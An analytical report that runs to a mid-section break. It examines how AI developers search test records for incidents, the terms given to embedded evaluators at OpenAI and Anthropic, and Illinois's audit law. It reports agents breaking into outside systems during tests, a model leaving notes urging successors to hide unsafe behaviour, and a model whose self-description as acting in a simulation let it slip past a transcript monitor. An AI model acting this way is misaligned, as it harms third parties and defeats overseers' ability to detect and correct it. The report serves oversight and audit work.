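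It also changed its explanation. In its July post, it described the cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures because, in their reasoning, the models generally treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. One of the three models had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, which the developer cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. When staff later re-ran that model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts.

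The search established what had happened, which auditors call the condition, within two days. Investigating the cause took about six more weeks, and Anthropic still has no single root cause for the worst case. A developer that wants to disclose quickly can publish the condition first and leave the cause open.

METR has agreed to investigate all four cases. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack largely lacked, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of incidents without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. A METR report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate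 from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Evaluators have also had to search their own records. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations, and promised more detail later.

### How long discovery took

The time between an event and its discovery is a useful measure of a logging system because it reflects three things that are hard to judge separately: whether the system recorded the event, whether anyone looked at the record, and whether they recognised what it showed. The time between discovery and publication measures how quickly the company tells others what it knows.

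Similar cases have come to light at other organisations. OpenAI (2026) described two on 4 August. In one, AISI deliberately gave models from OpenAI and another developer internet access during testing, and identified 19 events in which a model went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, Irregular left internet access open by mistake in a test of OpenAI's models. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its AI broke into systems it should not have entered. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

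| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| AISI's test of models from OpenAI and another developer | Test began 25 July | 28 July by AISI, which told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI: test run by Irregular | | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August |
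| OpenAI: foreign health databases (alleged) | | | By 16 November |
| Meta: outside systems | | | By 16 November |

The gap can be calculated only for the first three rows, because OpenAI does not date the events in Irregular's test and the two news reports give no dates for the last two cases. It was at most three days at AISI, about three months for the earliest of Anthropic's July cases, and between six and eight months for the fourth.

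AISI was faster because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. That kind of alarm works even if nobody reads the transcripts. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but took six days to tell OpenAI.

Irregular sent its message to OpenAI two days after learning of Anthropic's cases from Anthropic, so Anthropic's search probably helped uncover a problem at a competitor that used the same testing company. When several developers share a supplier, an auditor who finds a fault at one of them has a reason to check the others, if confidentiality terms allow it.

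The gap can be calculated only for incidents that somebody has found, so it makes a developer that never searches its old records look good. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and each developer's alarms catch five of them after a week. The first then searches its archive and finds the other five, each 30 weeks old, which raises its average gap to 15.5 weeks. The second doesn't search, and reports an average of one week.

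An auditor should therefore ask what share of the records the developer has searched, and how far back, before comparing gaps. Noting how each case was found also helps. No alarm caught any of Anthropic's four cases. A search prompted by another company's accident found three, and preparation for an outside review led to the other.

### California's claim of 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". KPBS reports that the state claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found on their own. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

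OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said that OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent report on the Hugging Face attack, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. In the parts of his statement that KPBS and The Vanguard USA quote, he neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

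Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. Eighty break-ins at outside organisations would be far worse than Anthropic's four, but eighty cases of an agent opening a forbidden web page might only reflect thorough logging. The state says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and alleges in its complaint that the company responded to subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Resolving the dispute requires a list that gives, for each incident, the date it happened, when and how it was discovered, and what the agent reached. OpenAI could provide this list in confidence, and compiling it should not take long if the company kept good records.

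### How many records a sample needs

Anthropic's reviews of samples failed to reveal the break-ins, and some arithmetic shows why this was to be expected. Rearranging the formula for sampling training episodes gives the number of records, *n*, needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case when a share *p* of them contains a problem:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p*, this is close to 3 divided by *p*.

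| Share of records with the problem | Records needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every case in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read about twice as many records.

It also assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, which was not true of Anthropic's July search. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a reviewer would have needed to read a random 39 per cent, about 55,000, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This would have been enough to reveal that something was wrong, but probably not to identify all three organisations. For the same chance of including all six, the reviewer would have needed to read 99 per cent of the runs, and reading all of them would have been simpler.

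Random sampling suits routine controls, which either fail fairly often or matter little if they fail once in 10,000 times. An auditor can learn a great deal from 299 records about whether runs have transcripts or whether staff signed the forms. She can also use sampling to check the control that failed at Anthropic. Break-ins were extremely rare, but test environments with internet access wrongly left open may be much more common. If one environment in 20 had this fault, checking 59 chosen at random would probably have revealed it, perhaps before any model attacked anyone.

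For the break-ins themselves, where a single case matters, the developer has to search all the records. Software makes this practical, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. But a program that scans millions of records may miss a large share of what it is looking for, while people who read 299 records carefully may miss very little. If the developer reports that it found no further cases, readers can't tell from that what share the program missed.

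### Measuring what a search misses

Anthropic's wider search found all four known cases again, but a search that missed half of all such cases would still have a 6 per cent chance of doing so. The staff who designed the search also knew what those cases looked like, so finding an unfamiliar kind of incident would have been a harder test.

Reading a sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag would expose a badly broken filter, but could not show that the filter had caught every rare event. About 472 million transcripts never reached Claude. If people read 3,000 of them and found no cases, up to about 0.1 per cent of the rest, or some 470,000 transcripts, could still plausibly contain one.

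Planted cases, like the planted faults used to test red teams, give a more useful answer. By the same sample-size formula, if someone hides 59 realistic incidents among the records and the search finds them all, its miss rate for incidents of that kind is probably below 5 per cent. With 299, it is probably below 1 per cent. The planted cases should enter before the first filter, because a test that starts with Claude's review would not measure incidents missed among the 472 million transcripts that never reached it.

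They should also vary in what the model writes about its own actions, because this can mislead a reviewer. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event on this case. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When staff removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

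But removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss incidents. In another of the cases, the monitor flagged the transcript only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it in its reasoning. A search of old logs should therefore cover each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and count a flag from either version.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that reviewing responses one at a time could further improve the search. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each computer response from the incident on its own, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three places during the incident. A reader that sees one response at a time is less likely to adopt the model's own account of events, though it may miss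 harm that becomes apparent only over many steps.

Records from outside the transcripts give the most independent check. A network log of every connection from a test environment would show contact with a real company regardless of what the model wrote, even if the developer had left the run off its list. The log could not show whether the contact did harm, but the auditor could use it to decide which transcripts to read first.

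## What outside assessors may see at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's staff noticed the January break-in because they were preparing files for METR, an outside reviewer. What a reviewer can discover depends largely on the developer's terms, such as which records she may open and whom she may question. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began letting in embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to systems or staff that outsiders can't normally reach. The two companies' terms differ greatly.

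### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, concerns the risk that AI agents working inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm there. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models internally. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

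METR tested the models itself and could read their chain of thought. It relied on evidence from the companies, supplied partly through questionnaires, to learn how they used and controlled their agents. If a company writes that its staff review every alert within an hour, METR can report this only as the company's claim unless it sees the alert records.

METR wrote a private report for each company. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts about the project, explains that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no editorial control over the report. A company could therefore withhold the non-public evidence for a conclusion from readers without being able to change the conclusion.

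METR (2025) had earlier used a similar mix of evidence to review a pilot risk report by Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so readers know which they have to take on trust.

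In the summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and they had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently what it removed, so readers can't tell whether something important is missing.

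### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. The new agreements go further. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that outsiders usually review a model shortly before its launch, so they may miss behaviour that appears during training or internal use.

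The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, and on the assessors' statements. A dash marks a term that these sources do not specify.

| Assessor | Question | Duration | Records | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data and results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
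| METR | Did OpenAI's largest RL run produce misbehaviour that its own tests and monitors missed? | – | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | – | – |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and what do they cover? | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, data on model behaviour, safety-case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results about internal-only models |
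| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | – | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI; Goodfire will also publish some |

METR has the most freedom to choose its own questions. It may decide what to search for and which experiments to try, but only within OpenAI's largest training run. That run is a sensible place to start, since a fault there could affect OpenAI's most capable models, but METR can't find a problem that arose in a smaller run or an older model. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

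Goodfire's work looks more like a technical service than an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. OpenAI's researchers will use the results to debug training runs, so the main readers of Goodfire's findings are the people whose work it examines. thezvi compares this to contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little assurance.

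### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research will look for subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has already seen such behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

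Apollo will test four claims:

- Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
- Even demanding tests and determined red-teamers fail to provoke it.
- No model has tried it while working for OpenAI's own staff.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, staff or monitors could detect that reasoning.

The access seems best suited to testing the claim about training. Apollo can study code, datasets and the results of RL runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards. It could look for tasks where deceptive attempts earned higher rewards than honest ones, then test checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on those tasks. If the deceptive behaviour became more common, that would be direct evidence against the claim.

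Apollo can run its own tests of the claim about evaluations, but a clean result would be hard to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of oversight. It also found that, as RL continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user had asked for.

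The claim about internal use is the hardest to support, because one overlooked case would make it false. Apollo would need to know which models OpenAI's staff used, for what work and over what period, before it could say what share of that use it had searched.

Apollo's confidence in its other findings depends partly on the claim about detectable reasoning. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything recognisable, Apollo could read every transcript, find no sign of a plan, and be wrong about both training and internal use. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. If the training report comes first, readers should treat any reassurance it draws from the models' written reasoning as provisional until they know how often that reasoning would reveal a plan.

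In a black-box test, an evaluator sends a model requests and reads its answers. White-box access also lets her study or alter the model's internal calculations, for instance to look for signs of deception that don't appear in the written text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) calls black-box tests useful for a preliminary assessment but argues that evaluations for loss of control now need more. For the OpenAI pilot, UA.News lists access to reasoning traces and permission to send requests to checkpoints, but no examination of the models' internals. If Apollo has to work without white-box access, its own argument from May would be a reason to be cautious about a clean result.

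### Attestation and redaction

Apollo may talk to OpenAI employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

In an invented example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for three days in October. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it. If not, Apollo can look for a three-day gap in the monitor's logs, which would prove the engineer's claim without anyone's permission. But if the agreed period ended in September, Apollo may have no access to the October logs, and can report only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation.

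Requiring proof is reasonable, since an engineer can misremember dates or repeat a rumour. The objection is that the company is one of the two possible sources of confirmation. A financial auditor can mention what a clerk told her without the finance director's agreement, though she would be unwise to rely on the clerk alone.

A request for attestation may also expose the person who spoke. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI's managers could probably guess which of them told Apollo. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking every team the same questions, so that no request points to one conversation.

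OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or could expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It has agreed not to withhold information or request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

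The promise about unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because evidence of a serious failure will often include real secrets. A transcript of a model evading a monitor may reveal how the monitor works. Apollo could keep a list of every refusal and redaction, with OpenAI's stated reason and the claim affected. If OpenAI cited security in response to 2 of 40 requests for evidence that supported its claims and 15 of 20 requests for evidence that counted against them, it should explain the difference, even if each reason sounded plausible on its own.

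### Transluce's review of the evaluations

Transluce's assessment is the closest of the four to an audit of the evaluation pipeline. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses after training to judge whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. The other three organisations mainly study models.

To judge a test's quality, an assessor can check whether the test detects its target behaviour. Suppose OpenAI has a test for models that lie about having finished a task. A model trained to lie in this way could serve as a positive control. Transluce could also read a sample of transcripts and judge for itself which answers were honest, then compare its judgements with the scorer's.

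Assessing coverage means looking for behaviours that no test examines. In a hypothetical example, a developer's safety case lists 12 kinds of misbehaviour that would make a model unsafe to use. The developer has 40 evaluations, of which 25 test whether the model lies to users and none tests whether it weakens the code of its own monitors. Even if all 40 were excellent, the set would still miss something important. Transluce can compare the safety case with the evaluations because it will receive both. It should also draw up its own list of misbehaviours, or it will miss whatever OpenAI's list omits.

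Unlike readers of a system card, Transluce has the evaluations themselves and unreleased models to try them on. But it has only six weeks to examine them, and OpenAI selects the models and approves the researchers Transluce may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Transluce may see only documents OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones has some reason for hostility, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the limits broadly agrees with other accounts.

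Under the terms, Transluce will get "relevant" results, and it needs to know who decides which are relevant. If OpenAI supplies only the results it reported, Transluce can judge the tests but can't tell whether staff dropped an unfavourable run. A list of all runs from the computing cluster would let Transluce check.

The first assessment also leaves out how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI and Transluce intend to cover this in early 2027, when Transluce would get wider access and information about how results affect those decisions. If OpenAI follows through, Transluce could check whether managers had the results in time and whether poor results changed anything.

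The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters for Transluce because developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside does. The most worrying failure of an evaluation could therefore be one that Transluce can't publish. Transluce could still tell OpenAI about it, which may be enough to get the test repaired, but the public report would show fewer problems than Transluce found.

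### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

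Anthropic's outside assessors are tasked with, among other things, verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. This is a compliance audit, the third kind of objective on GAO's list. The published questions in OpenAI's four agreements include nothing similar. Anthropic said it was still working out the details.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy, and experiments in another field suggest that who pays auditors can change what they report.

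Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude and that Accenture would have a business group built around the model. The two companies also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new AI products. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract from a damaging report on Claude, because its consultants help clients use the model.

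On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, evaluators should not belong to an AI company, accept payment that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the consultants who sell services based on Claude would help, but both groups would still work for the same company.

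METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

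Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design) remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. But Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. That exception could matter because a design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down would make its chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

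Critics have questioned METR's independence as well. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens for using them. It also has other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. These arrangements address the concern about fees better than the one about personal ties. METR could address the latter by naming any assessor who has worked for the company or is close to someone there.

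METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio's review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's; METR only | Similar to the second tier |

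Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture may therefore have to wait some time for the access it was promised.

### The gap between OpenAI's pledge and its agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Several critics think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Those two are presumably Apollo and Transluce.

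Even Apollo's access to staff has limits. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. An employee who thinks a test is misleading may not be on a list that managers drew up, and may not want managers present when explaining why.

None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, which is a serious loss for an auditor. Suppose someone lowered a red-teamer's finding from high severity to medium the day before a launch. The official record might give only the new rating and a short reason, while the messages could show who asked for the change and whether anyone objected. Staff write these messages as events happen, so the messages are usually better evidence than a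 manager's explanation three months later.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to hesitate over giving assessors access to Slack, because the same channels hold personal conversations, trade secrets and legal advice. As a compromise, the assessor could choose search terms and dates, and a lawyer could remove privileged messages and report how many they removed. This would take more work than opening Slack to everyone on the team, but it would be much better than excluding Slack.

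thezvi also objects that none of the agreements covers what he considers an evaluator's primary function, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems to be the most important criticism. Apollo could establish that a model did not subvert its safeguards, and METR could find faults in a training run, without either of them learning whether managers had ignored a required review. OpenAI's own policy would supply the criteria for such a check.

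In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who had not yet received approval, and could use a set process to get a company statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for its safety claims.

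ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the September White House accord, which included independent assessment of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that accord, but thezvi points out that Altman's pledge was stronger.

The lack of standards explains why terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of the pledge. "Employee-like" is vague, but most employees aren't restricted to a list of colleagues they can talk to, and Anthropic had given METR access much closer to an employee's a month before. OpenAI's prediction that access will grow is plausible, since Transluce's planned second assessment already goes further than the first. The prediction will be easy to check by the middle of 2027, when OpenAI should have renewed or widened some of these agreements, or let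 them end.

Even so, both companies have some reason to worry about leaks. Reuters reported in October that each had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer can reasonably ask how an assessor will protect what it sees. Secrecy can also protect the assessor's work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from preparing its model for them.

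### Three dismissed employees

The dispute over access intensified because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the November terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

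One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

If the researchers broke a clear rule, OpenAI had a defensible reason to act. Embedded assessment depends on staff knowing what they may share, and a company that tolerated unauthorised disclosures to people it trusted would find it harder to forbid other disclosures. The researchers saw the negotiations from inside, but they also have a personal dispute with OpenAI. Their argument about the November terms does not depend on who is right about the dismissals, because anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge.

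An auditor judging the dismissals would need the rule in force at the time, a record of what each person shared and with whom, and evidence of how OpenAI handled similar cases. The dismissals would be harder to justify if OpenAI had punished nobody for comparable disclosures to a customer or supplier.

thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified. That is plausible, particularly if staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong. OpenAI could reduce the fear by stating in writing what information employees may give assessors and promising not to punish them for giving it. Without such a rule, an assessor who hears no complaints can't tell whether staff have none or are afraid to voice them.

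### When an assessor cannot get the evidence

A scope limitation arises when an auditor cannot obtain evidence she needs. If the gap affects only a defined part of the subject, she can qualify her conclusion, for example by writing that the records she examined were complete but that she could not examine those from one laboratory. If the missing evidence could overturn the whole conclusion, she has to decline to give one. The PCAOB's rule for audits of financial controls is stricter and does not allow a qualified conclusion when a company restricts the scope.

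An auditor who declines to reach a conclusion has found the claim neither true nor false, and is not accusing the company of anything. A company with something to hide might prefer this result to an adverse one, so the auditor should report what evidence was missing, who withheld it and why.

Apollo's claim about internal use shows how this could work. Suppose that OpenAI's staff ran a million agent sessions in a year, and that OpenAI and Apollo agreed to examine three months of one model's sessions, 200,000 in total. Suppose also that Apollo searched them all and found no attempt at subversion.

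The parties chose those sessions by model and date, so finding no attempts in them doesn't show that attempts were rare across the whole year. Another model might have attempted subversion 500 times in the other 800,000 sessions, and the search would still have found nothing. If the sessions had been a random fifth of the total, and the search had missed nothing, Apollo could have concluded that there were probably no more than about 13 attempts in the year. With 14, the chance that all of them fell outside the sample would have been 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent.

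Different access would support different conclusions. Anthropic does not define its tiers by these records, so the match in the table is only approximate.

| What Apollo could examine | Closest tier at Anthropic | Strongest justified conclusion if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Only sessions that OpenAI's monitors had flagged | First | None on the claim; Apollo can describe the flagged sessions |
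| All sessions of one model over three months | Second | No attempts found for that model and period |
| The same, without those from one confidential project | Second | No attempts found for that model and period, except in that project, which Apollo could not examine |
| All million sessions, with freedom to question staff and check how OpenAI recorded them | Third | No attempts found in internal use that year |

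Even the conclusion in the bottom row is weaker than Apollo's original claim that no model attempted subversion. To support that claim, Apollo would have to measure how many attempts its search missed, perhaps by planting examples, and the claim would still depend on the models' reasoning being detectable.

The access OpenAI has listed for the first stage of its agreement with Apollo includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. Flagged behaviours alone would be a poor basis for judging internal use, because they would leave out any attempt the monitors missed. If the second stage offers no wider set of sessions, Apollo should decline to draw a conclusion about internal use. If it offers complete records for certain models and months, a limited conclusion would be justified, as long as every statement of it names those models and months. A press release that shortened it to "Apollo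 found no subversion at OpenAI" would be misleading.

This problem may already have arisen. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale likewise said the limits might prevent a definitive finding. The report may concern the restrictions Apollo disclosed at the outset rather than a new one. If OpenAI reduced the scope after work began, Apollo should publish the date and reason along with the original terms, so that readers can see whether the reduction came before or after the assessors had started to find something.

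## Audits required by law, and the designs proposed for them

The assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work under agreements that each company negotiated and could narrow or let expire. A law can make an audit compulsory and fix some of the terms in advance. Illinois has such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act draws on laws in California and New York, but neither requires an outside audit.

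### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue. A developer is covered if it has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would not need an audit.

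From 1 January 2028, the act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The act sets no deadline for the first report and does not define the period an audit must cover, so an auditor hired in January 2028 could examine the previous year, the previous month or a single day.

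The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, testing models against those thresholds, safeguards, decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and incident response. The act doesn't specify how strict the thresholds should be or how many tests are enough.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and published reports. Since that section also obliges the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must check compliance with both the act and the framework. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements where possible, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

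The assessment of internal controls is the part most relevant to the evaluation pipeline. An auditor could use it to learn whether the software saves every transcript, or whether anyone outside the testing team checks the figures. But the act gives no criteria for good controls and does not define "substantially" or "material". The auditor could borrow financial auditing's materiality test and treat a deviation as material if it might have changed a decision about a model.

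The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, so the audit does not clearly cover it. The legislature may have meant the audit to cover it, since the act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developers publish. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the developer's systems. It also lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to take notes or to copy or keep anything. These restrictions protect secrets, but if an auditor traces 60 results to their transcripts and can't record which ones, a second auditor can't check the work. A ban on notes could also conflict with the act's requirement that auditors follow generally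 accepted auditing standards, which require them to document their evidence.

Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. The developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also has a business built around Anthropic's model.

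Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

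The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterward, and must keep anything it redacts from published documents for five years. The act does not require it to keep transcripts, lists of runs or the scorer's code. Unless its framework commits it to keeping its test records, a developer could delete them months before hiring an auditor, who could report that they were missing but could not recover them.

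### Which rules protect the test records

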